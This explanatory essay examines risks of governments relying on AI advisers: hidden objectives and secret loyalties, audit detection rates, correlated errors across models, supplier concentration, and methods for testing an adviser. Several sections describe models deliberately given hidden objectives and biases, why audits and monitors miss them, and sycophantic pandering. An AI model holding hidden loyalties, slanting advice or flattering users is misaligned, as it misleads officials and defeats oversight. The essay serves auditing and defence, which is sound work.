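The investigator was an AI system that questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone and over 50% with the best tools. In a revised version of the paper, Sheshadri and colleagues put these figures at 35.5% and 58.0%. In the most successful tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, and the investigator received all the responses together.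 Tools for examining the audited model's internal activity helped less on average but were very useful in some cases.

Behaviours that appeared in nearly every conversation, such as flattery and self-promotion, were easy to find, while those confined to certain contexts were the hardest because the investigator usually never saw them. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an investigator who never mentioned Anthropic would not see the bias. In one group of tests, the investigator found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone, and in 14 or 15 using some of the other tools.

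Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a behaviour appears in a share $q$ of possible questions, an auditor who asks $n$ questions at random will see it at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a behaviour affects one question in 1,000, a tester who asks 200 questions has only an 18% chance of seeing it, and would need to ask about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. Even if the behaviour appeared, a single slanted answer might look like an ordinary mistake. A loyalty that affected only advice about one company's contracts could be this rare in general use and still influence every decision that mattered to the company.

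An audit that finds nothing provides weak reassurance. Suppose a ministry initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its adviser has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm.

| Chance that the audit finds an objective that exists | Remaining chance of one after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 58% | 2.2% |
| 37% | 3.2% |
| 6% (1 in 16) | 4.7% |

A real audit could be harder or easier than *AuditBench*. The investigator knew that each model had something to find, which a ministry would not know, and its ten guesses were generous. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added so narrowly may be easier to detect than ones that develop more diffusely. But the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, and a stronger one might do better. Success also varied with how the researchers had made the models, from an average of 51%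 for the easiest group to 22% for the hardest. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment by Lamerton and Roger in which direct questioning never exposed a narrow secret loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) describes a different weakness of monitoring an adviser's everyday answers, which is that false alarms can outnumber correct flags when few answers serve a hidden objective. Suppose 10 of an adviser's 10,000 answers serve one, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the innocent answers. It will flag 9 of the 10 and about 500 innocent answers, so fewer than one flag in 50 will be correct. If it flagged only 0.1% of the innocent answers, there would be about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of the flags would be correct.

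### Treating a model as a possible insider

Governments already have procedures for insider risks, which come from people with authorised access who might use it to do harm. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, propose that the US government extend these procedures to AI models. The official definitions cover careless staff as well as spies, so an agency could apply them to a model without first deciding whether a model can intend anything.

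Under the proposal, agencies would test each model in the setting where they plan to use it, try to provoke bad behaviour, and then monitor it continuously. They would also add controls to limit the damage if both the tests and the monitoring failed. The rules would state in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access, much as existing rules do for people with security clearances.

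Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That overstates the similarity for an adviser that only writes text, which can't carry files out of a building. They acknowledge that models which sabotage or blackmail in laboratory tests won't necessarily do so in use. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour and could benefit if such tests became mandatory.

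The proposal is mainly about leaks, sabotage and theft, and some of its controls would do little about slanted advice. An agency can stop a model from leaking by blocking its access to outside networks, but a model can steer a minister with nothing more than permission to give advice. Human insiders have done this too. Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote assessments of Cuba for the American government while spying for Cuba for about 16 years before her arrest in 2001. Her colleagues could check her facts, but they had no way to ask her the same question a thousand times with one detail changed. Investigators can do that with a model if they have a copy of the version that gave the advice.

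*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives other reasons why a secret loyalty may be easier to catch than an accidental objective. Every secret loyalty has a beneficiary, and the post estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly heads of AI companies and senior officials of powerful states. It suggests testing for loyalty to each. A ministry could ask for advice on the same contract several times, changing only the company's name. The same person is also unlikely to have compromised several AI companies, so models from different companies could check one another's work.

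Cross-checking models against each other does not reliably reveal hidden loyalties, because honest models also disagree. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, gave several models the same checklist for analysing AI policies. ChatGPT and Claude identified provisions on cybersecurity and audits in a Biden-era rule about exports of AI technology, while Grok treated the rule almost entirely as an export control. Across the full set of policies, ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several goals. An official who treated every such difference as a sign of disloyalty would never finish investigating.

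### The case for worrying about ordinary error and lobbying instead

No public evidence shows that a government's AI adviser has had a secret loyalty. Researchers deliberately created the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* and the steering advisers in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. The findings from models in public use are milder: Grok's searches, an instruction that users soon discovered, and a tendency to treat the model's maker leniently. Srivastav and colleagues found outputs from public models that matched all ten of their categories of "hidden intention", but they chose prompts likely to produce such outputs and did not measure how common they are. Their categories also include vague answers and excessive caution, which can occur without a hidden aim.

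A sceptic can add that ordinary mistakes are far more common than slanted answers. Suppose an adviser gets 10% of its answers wrong, and there is a 2% chance that it has a hidden objective, which would slant 5% of its answers. On average, 1,000 answers would then include 100 ordinary errors and one slanted answer. On these numbers, an official with an hour to spare should spend it checking for ordinary errors.

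However, counting answers doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A single slanted answer about a £400 million contract could do more harm than a hundred wrong dates. Ordinary errors point in different directions, so some cancel out over many decisions, but slanted answers all push the same way, and whoever planted the objective would aim it at the decisions worth most to them.

Lobbying is also a much better documented source of slanted advice than secretly loyal AI models. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years, American state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model texts, many written by industries and interest groups. More than 2,100 became law. AI companies can also lobby governments openly, so they don't need a secretly loyal model to influence AI policy. Legislators can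 at least ask who wrote a bill and discount it accordingly, but nobody can discount an interest they don't know about.

The sceptic is probably right about where an office should spend most of its checking time at present. But the lack of confirmed cases is a weaker reason to ignore hidden objectives altogether, because auditors who relied on conversation alone missed nearly two-thirds of the behaviours researchers had planted. Some checks also address both worries. For example, an official who asks for all the studies on a food tax cut can see which ones the first answer omitted, whether the cause was a mistake, a lobbyist's report or a hidden objective.

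## Many offices using the same few models

Suppose a prime minister asks the finance, welfare and agriculture ministries whether shops would pass on most of a food tax cut, and all three say yes. Their agreement would be strong evidence if the ministries had worked separately. But if an official in each ministry asked the same chatbot, the three answers are little better evidence than one.

Suppose each source is right 80% of the time, and the prime minister starts with no view either way. One yes makes it 80% likely that shops would pass on the cut. Three independent yeses make it 98% likely, because three sources are all right 64 times as often as they are all wrong (0.8³ against 0.2³). Three copies of one chatbot's answer leave it at 80%, so a prime minister who doesn't know that they all came from the same chatbot will be far too confident.

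### Similar wording, similar opinions and correlated errors

Homogenisation is the narrowing of the range of views when many people consult the same or similar models. Researchers also use the word for texts that sound alike, which matters much less to a government. Three briefings with the same stock phrases can still recommend different things for different reasons. Shared phrases can even help a reader notice that the briefings have a common source.

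Similar opinions do more damage. If every ministry's adviser weighs prices, jobs and public debt in much the same way, some options never reach the prime minister and fewer people object to the ones that do. This can happen even if every factual claim is correct.

Correlated errors are mistakes that several advisers tend to make on the same questions. Governments rely on one office to catch another's mistakes, and they lose that protection if both offices are wrong on the same question. The Swiss guidelines that encourage automating consultations between federal offices carry this risk, since a model could comment on a proposal it helped to draft.

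Frequent agreement between advisers doesn't prove that their errors are correlated. Two advisers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will agree on about 90% of yes-or-no questions because both are usually right. Briefings written in different styles can still contain the same wrong estimate, so varied wording doesn't prove that the advice is independent.

### How many independent advisers a group is worth

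Suppose $n$ advisers estimate the same number, their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

If the errors were independent, $m$ advisers would have an average with error variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

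$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

| Correlation of errors | 3 advisers | 20 advisers | 100 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

However many advisers a government consults, the effective number of independent advisers can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between them. If $r$ is 0.5, going from 20 advisers to 100 raises the effective number by less than 0.1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI models that judge other models' answers.

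The formula assumes all the advisers are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. It also leaves out any constant bias they share. If every model overestimates the jobs a policy would create by 10%, averaging won't remove that error even if $r$ is zero.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models resemble one another. The researchers gave models 100 open-ended tasks, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per task from each model. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0.

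Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is too easy. Answers to different requests don't share a topic, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar beside them. The researchers instead took answers to the same request and compared pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two models had the same idea.

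This removes much of the original result, but not all of it. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither paper includes human answers to the same requests, which is a larger gap because people also often compare time to a river. Jiang and colleagues now describe their random pairs only as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

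*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 openly available models with human answers to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. About three people answered each prompt. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people and 0.857 for repeated answers from the same model. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque.

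The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, and this extra length could make the models' answers look more alike. Davey and colleagues cut all the answers to the same maximum length and found that this hardly changed the result for a single model. They did not report the same check for different models, so the gap between 0.750 and 0.657 is less certain.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and counted exact matches instead of using similarity scores. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. In 18 of 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of their answers were "mustard."

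These studies make it likely that models resemble one another more than people do, though by less than the first paper suggested. None of them measured errors, since an answer like "oak" isn't wrong. For a ministry, the similarity could narrow the range of options it considers. If twenty offices each ask a chatbot for one way to help poor households with food prices, many may get the same suggestion, and those that reject it may all get the same second one.

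### Whether models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Government ministries that each choose the best available model may therefore be choosing models that tend to make the same mistakes.

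The same pattern appears in law, a subject close to government work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions. If a question has one plausible wrong answer and two silly ones, people who have never met will also make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that researchers have to account for how tempting each wrong answer is. The prime minister gets false reassurance whatever the cause of the shared mistake, but a human economist would help if the models share a gap in their training and might not if the question misleads everyone.

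These percentages can't go into the formula as $r$, because they don't show how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that directly. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent advisers. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

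Using models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation between models' errors was only 0.05 lower across companies than within them, and the most similar pair was a Claude model from Anthropic and a Gemini model from Google. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, their errors became slightly more correlated.

Kohli's models are no longer the newest, and judging pairs of sentences is very different from forecasting the effects of a tax. The majority view on some pairs may also be debatable. The value of $r$ for policy advice could be well above or below 0.39, and it probably varies by subject. It seems likely to be high for questions where nearly all the published evidence comes from one country, since every model has learned from the same few studies.

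### Whether people's policy views converge

Even if models give similar advice, the people who read it may not become more alike in their views. A large experiment found no sign that discussing policy with a model narrowed the spread of opinion. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and voting, and the rest discussed travel. The standard deviation of policy views, measured on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1 in the policy group, which was not significantly different from the change in the travel group. It fell by 0.13 when earlier groups of citizens discussed the same proposals with one another.

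But the six models moved people's average views in much the same way, with no significant differences overall. A shared shift can damage policy even if views stay as far apart as before. Suppose three officials estimate that shops would pass on 40%, 60% and 80% of a food tax cut, and the truth is 60%. Their errors cancel out, so the average is right. If the same model raises each estimate by 10 points, the officials disagree as much as before, but their average is 10 points too high.

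The shift isn't always an error, because officials who learn the same true fact should all change their views in the same direction. In the experiment, the models tended to move views in the same direction as the earlier discussions between citizens had, and Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence was mostly beneficial.

Other studies did find that opinions narrowed, but under more specific conditions. Hruschka and Appel (2026) report two experiments with 1,035 Americans, whose views on polarised topics became less extreme after a chatbot argued against them. However, the researchers had programmed the chatbot to disagree, and an ordinary chatbot is more likely to agree with the user. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people prepared for a group discussion with or without AI. Discussion brought opinions closer together in every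 condition, but did so most among people who had prepared with AI, even though people changed their views by about the same amount overall.

Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that all the major chatbots nudged users away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones that experts favour. The users were simulated, as Hvylya notes, so the analysis measures what chatbots would say to people, not how people would respond. A sycophantic chatbot that drifts towards each user's starting view, as in *AI Pandering*, will instead help to keep users' views apart.

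All these experiments involved members of the public or simulated users, usually in a single conversation, whereas officials use chatbots for months and write for readers who use them too. For officials, the common shift that Hewitt and colleagues found probably matters more than the change in spread, because a ministry's briefing depends more on its estimate than on how far its staff disagree.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

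Ten of eleven AI tools at Britain's Cabinet Office run on models from American companies. Austria's government-wide GovGPT currently runs on one French model. Tools with different names, built by different departments, may rely on the same model, so counting tools can overstate how many separate advisers a government has.

Central bankers have warned about this kind of concentration for some time. *Artificial intelligence and central banks* (Zhang, 2025), a speech by an official of the Bank for International Settlements, lists "third-party dependence" on a few providers among the main limitations of AI for central banks. Zhang adds that a central bank that runs its own models instead has more control over them but needs costly equipment and skilled staff.

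The warnings combine three different risks. The first is that a service stops working and many offices lose their adviser at the same time, however good its advice is. The dependence also extends to the cloud services that models run on. The Next Web (2026) reports that 95% of central and local public bodies in Britain spent money on the largest cloud computing companies in 2023/24.

A supplier or its government may also cut off access. In July 2026, a British parliamentary committee pointed to American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later restrictions on OpenAI's. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology.

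Finally, a supplier can change its model without asking its customers. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members of this Bank of England advisory group discussing how little control firms have over updates, which often arrive at short notice. In a government, an update could change the advice in dozens of offices on the same day. If the new version is more optimistic about tax cuts, several ministries might raise their forecasts together, as though the evidence had changed.

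A second supplier is a good remedy for outages and lost access, even if its model makes all the same mistakes as the first. But changing suppliers takes time. In a report, Bank of England experts expect that AI use will probably grow faster than the ease of replacing a provider, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England*.

### When regulators and the firms they supervise use the same model

A regulator's review is worth most when the regulator notices what the firm missed. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to look for flaws in its plans for a crisis, and the model misses 10% of them. The regulator then checks the plans with a model that also misses 10%. If $p$ is the share that each model misses and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, the share of flaws that both miss is

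$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both miss | Share of the bank's misses that the regulator catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Each model is as accurate in the last row as in the first, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model to grade another. The grading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In several cases it overrated models from its own company even more.

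A bank that knows which model the regulator uses could also revise its documents until that model flags no problems. The bank could do this without lying, but the revisions may hide the flaws rather than fix them.

The overlap is easy to imagine in finance, where British firms already use a lot of AI from outside suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) warns that if a whole industry monitors itself with one model, it gets "a defensive monoculture with a shared blind spot". It also says that no regulatory regime yet treats suppliers of such models as critical third parties, the category for suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms.

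Similar models could also lead banks to act alike. Zhang warns that banks might all sell the same assets in a crisis, which would drive prices down further. In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published a related warning in Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). The ECB found that institutions could face shared risks even if they used AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A central bank that relied on the same model as the banks might expect calm for the same reasons.

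*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that a single firm can't see how many others depend on the same supplier. A regulator can ask every firm which supplier it uses, and then use something else for its own checks. It may still want access to the firms' model, since running it is a good way to learn which mistakes the firms are likely to make.

### Human advisers think alike too

Shared errors in economic policy are much older than chatbots. Economists read the same journals, train at a fairly small number of universities and follow fashions. After the 2008 financial crisis, Queen Elizabeth asked why nobody had seen it coming, and a group of British experts wrote to her blaming "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". Before the crisis, banks, investors and regulators had also relied on ratings from the same three agencies, which gave their highest grade to many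 mortgage investments that later failed.

The correlation among AI advisers should be compared with the correlation among people. Kohli estimated that ten people's answers to each question were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But these were ordinary people judging sentences, scored against the majority view of people like themselves. The correlation among economists at three finance ministries might be much closer to that among the models.

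AI can also widen the range of options an office considers. In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) accept that a model can present more perspectives than any one person, though perhaps fewer than a real group. A small office with one economist may therefore gain a good deal from a chatbot while the government as a whole loses variety.

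Much of the harm from offices using the same model depends on when officials consult it. Suppose three ministries each think of four ways to lower food costs, for a total of nine different ideas. If they instead ask a chatbot that gives each of them the same six, every ministry considers more options than before, but the government as a whole considers three fewer. If the ministries write their own lists before consulting the chatbot, the government keeps its nine ideas and adds any new ones from the six.

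### Whether several models are better than one

An office can reduce this problem by asking several models and going with the majority, but each added model helps less than the one before. At the correlation Kohli measured, a second model raises the effective number of advisers from 1 to 1.4, a third raises it to 1.7, and a ninth adds only 0.04.

Voting among several models did little to improve on the best single model. Kohli's panel of nine scored 72.0% on one set of questions, against 71.8% for the best model, and did worse than it on the other sets. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best model was right 90.5% of the time. However, an office often doesn't know which model is best for its question. Kohli's nine models averaged about 67.5% on the set where the panel scored 72.0%, so voting was still better than picking one of them at random.

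At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but on questions with four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. An official with 15 answers would still have to recognise the right one.

Disagreement between models is more useful than a vote. In Kohli's first set, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and only 63.1% of the time when they didn't. An office could therefore ask two or three models and have its staff focus on the questions where they differ. It should still check the rest, because the models won't disagree when they all make the same error.

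Using several models also helps an office collect more varied options. Davey and colleagues found that switching to a different model produced more variety than asking the same one again. Rewording the request is less reliable. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for originality, the answers became measurably more varied, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

Adding a source whose errors are unrelated to the models' training helps far more than adding another model. Suppose a ministry has averaged estimates from 20 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Together, they are worth 1.9 independent advisers. Adding 80 more such models would bring that to 2.0. Adding a single estimate that is as accurate as one model's but has independent errors, perhaps from the tax office's own records of prices after an earlier tax cut, would bring it to 2.9 if the ministry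 gave it the right weight.

Using a variety of models lowers average accuracy if some offices get a worse one. If the best model is right 90% of the time and the next best 85%, a government that gives each of them to half its offices will average 87.5%. For routine questions that no other office will review, every office may as well use the best model. The case for variety is strongest where one institution checks another, as when a finance ministry reviews a spending request or a regulator examines a bank.

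## How to test an adviser before relying on it

Suppose a finance ministry is choosing an AI adviser on fuel tax. Petrol prices have risen sharply, and the minister has to decide whether to cut the tax by 5p a litre. The ministry's economists currently answer such questions with a forecasting spreadsheet and a file of earlier studies. The example and its results are invented, but most of the tests come from published research.

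### Start with the decisions

The ministry should first list the questions it wants to ask. A model can be good at some kinds of question and poor at others, so each kind needs its own check.

| Question | What kind it is | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much will fuel tax raise next quarter? | Forecast | Wait for the receipts |
| How far would a 5p cut lower pump prices? | Cause and effect | Compare with tax changes elsewhere |
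| Which households spend most on fuel? | Existing fact | Recalculate from survey data |
| Should the government cut the tax? | Facts and values | Check the facts, then ask which values would reverse the advice |

An organization should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any test results. Otherwise, people who already want to buy the product can usually find some measure on which it did well.

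Testing an adviser with questions that have known answers takes the least effort, so it should come first. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recounts that the European Parliament gave the public a model for searching its archives, and the model got basic facts wrong, including who was the first president of the European Commission. A few dozen such questions might have exposed the problem before the launch. The fuel tax adviser should at least answer correctly when asked for the current rate, last year's receipts and the dates of recent changes.

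### Compare the adviser with the economists

An adviser that makes mistakes may still be better than the advice the ministry has now. To find out, the economists and the AI should answer the same questions on the same day, without seeing each other's answers. For forecasts, the ministry can then add up the squared errors $E$ of each and calculate

$$\text{score} = \frac{E_{\text{economists}} - E_{\text{AI}}}{E_{\text{economists}} + E_{\text{AI}}}$$

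A score of 1 means that the AI made no errors, 0 means that the AI and the economists did equally well, and a negative score means that the AI did worse. Suppose the economists' forecasts of fuel tax receipts miss by £30 million, £10 million, £20 million and £40 million over four quarters, and the AI's miss by £20 million, £20 million, £10 million and £30 million. The squared errors add up to 3,000 for the economists and 1,800 for the AI, so the score is (3,000 − 1,800) / (3,000 + 1,800), or 0.25.

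*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this form to compare four AI models with professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. The models searched the web and estimated 16 US economic indicators before their official release. The paper weights each error by its likely effect on share prices. A finance ministry could instead weight errors by how much money they would cost.

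Over about six months, OpenAI's GPT-5 tied with the economists, scoring +0.004, and the other three models did somewhat worse. But results varied widely by indicator. Some models clearly beat the economists on production and housing, while the models generally did worse on spending and inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. A ministry that cares about petrol prices should therefore pay more attention to the inflation results than to the overall score.

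A ministry should test the whole product it plans to use, including the search tool, instructions and documents, because a result for the underlying model may not apply to that product. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both alone and as a team, in which one copy did the research and another checked it. The single model scored −0.080 and the team scored +0.020. The single model often departed too far from the economists' consensus, and it got the direction of the surprise right only 38% of the time, compared with 54% for the team.

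Four quarters are far too few to judge whether the AI forecasts better than the economists. Suppose the AI gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and the economists get 75%, and that on a quarter of the questions only one of them is right. With 100 questions, chance alone would typically throw the measured gap off by about 5 points, as much as the real gap. The ministry would need roughly 380 questions for a 5-point gap to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. It can reach that number sooner by adding related questions, such as weekly pump prices and monthly fuel sales.

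### Use questions that nobody can answer yet

Asking a model to "forecast" past years provides hundreds of test questions at once, but the outcomes may be in the model's training data. Researchers often try to keep this from affecting the forecasts by telling the model to ignore anything it learned about later events.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether models obey an instruction to ignore knowledge from after a given date. They gave three models figures for US interest rates, growth and inflation and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the real date of the figures, such as May 2005. The other gave the same figures but claimed the date was February 2030. Both versions told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002. If the models had obeyed, the date should have made no difference.

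The researchers collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. None of the three models passed. A model could also fail because it reacts oddly to dates in general, so the researchers compared forecasts for different future dates. These differences were mostly smaller, so knowledge of later events is the likelier explanation.

A model's stated reasons don't show whether it recalled the answer from its training data. In one reply, Kimi-K2 predicted that the US interest rate would rise from 3% to 5% by May 2006, citing the central bank's behavior in the 1990s. The rate did reach 5% that month. An economist could reasonably have made the same argument in 2005, but a model whose training data included the outcome could have produced it too.

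Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn about such leaks and against assuming that good test results will carry over to real use. The best AI teams now nearly match professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus, as Wilson reported, but the ministry can't tell from this how its own adviser will do on fuel tax.

The safest test uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that once the answer to a question is public, that question is useless for testing later models. The ministry therefore needs someone to keep writing new questions.

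Predictions about a tax cut's effects are harder to score, but governments change fuel taxes fairly often. When another country announces a change, the ministry can ask the adviser how far pump prices there will move over the next month compared with prices in a neighbouring country. The test is imperfect because something else may affect only one of the countries, but a few dozen cases would be much better evidence than a persuasive explanation.

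### Check whether 80% means 80%

An adviser is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence prove correct. Suppose the fuel tax adviser makes 200 forecasts with these results:

| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 80% | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

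This adviser is well calibrated when it is unsure and overconfident otherwise. If the minister wants to be at least 75% sure that drivers would get most of the tax cut before going ahead, the adviser's stated confidence of 80% would be enough, but its record suggests the real chance is about 68%.

Overconfidence is common among AI models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on 167 wrong answers by models from six companies. Stated confidence was at least 80% for 72% of these answers and below 50% for only 9%. OpenAI's model was about 98% confident on average and right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's model was close to its accuracy, except when the evidence was buried. Evidence may well be buried when an official pastes in forty pages about fuel tax.

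A badly calibrated adviser can still be useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model how likely it was to resolve each of several open mathematical problems. On the 87 problems in the final analysis, its average estimate was 62%, and it resolved about 10%. But there was a 71% chance that it had given a randomly chosen problem it resolved a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one it didn't. The ministry could therefore use an adviser's stated confidence to decide which answers to check first, even if it doesn't believe the percentages.

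One number that combines accuracy and calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a claim that proves true and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. An adviser that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time scores

$$0.7 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.25$$

which is exactly what it would score by answering 50% every time. If it said 70% instead, its score would improve to 0.21 without a single additional correct answer.

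The ministry has to test calibration on the kinds of questions it will ask. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model in the study was overconfident when forecasting dates or answering yes-or-no questions. The ministry also cannot simply choose the most accurate model, because the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

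This test also needs a lot of questions. If a perfectly calibrated adviser makes 50 claims with 80% confidence, between about 69% and 91% of them could prove right by chance. With 400 claims, the range narrows to between 76% and 84%. The economists should state their confidence too, since the ministry probably doesn't know how well calibrated they are.

### Repeat the question and change one detail

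The ministry should vary the asker's party and the source of a claim, as AlgorithmWatch did in its tests with invented emails and relabelled arguments. It should also vary the wording and ask every version several times.

Suppose the test uses three askers (the governing party, the opposition and someone unidentified), three sources for a claim about petrol prices (an oil industry group, an environmental group and none) and four wordings. That makes 36 prompts, and asking each ten times gives 360 answers, 120 for each asker. If the adviser supports the tax cut in 60% of its answers to the governing party and 45% of its answers to the opposition, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 50.

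An adviser may reasonably discuss government finances with one office and household budgets with another, but its estimate of how far pump prices would fall should be the same for both.

A fair rewording of a question keeps its meaning the same. "Surely a 5p cut would help poor drivers?" is not a fair rewording of "Would a 5p cut help poor drivers?" because it adds an opinion. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a test of AI systems that handle email, kept every fact, number and name the same in each new version. An AI model checked that each version still asked for the same information and sounded like something a person would type, and two of the researchers then labelled 120 versions by hand. With these controls, a different answer is a fault in the model rather than in the test.

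The order of the options matters too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tested models that stand in for people in surveys. When the researchers reversed the order of the answers to a question about interest in politics, the share of people choosing a particular answer changed by about 4 percentage points. Three models' answers hardly changed, but Mistral's shifted by almost 11 points. The ministry could list "cut, freeze, raise" in half its prompts and "raise, freeze, cut" in the other half.

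Asking the opposite question can expose an adviser that gives the same wrong answer each time. In the same benchmark, a model called Scout repeated its answers 93% of the time, yet gave contradictory answers to about 21% of personality questions with opposite meanings. If the fuel tax adviser agrees that drivers would get most of a tax cut, and later agrees that fuel companies would keep most of it, at least one of those answers is wrong and could mislead whoever relies on it.

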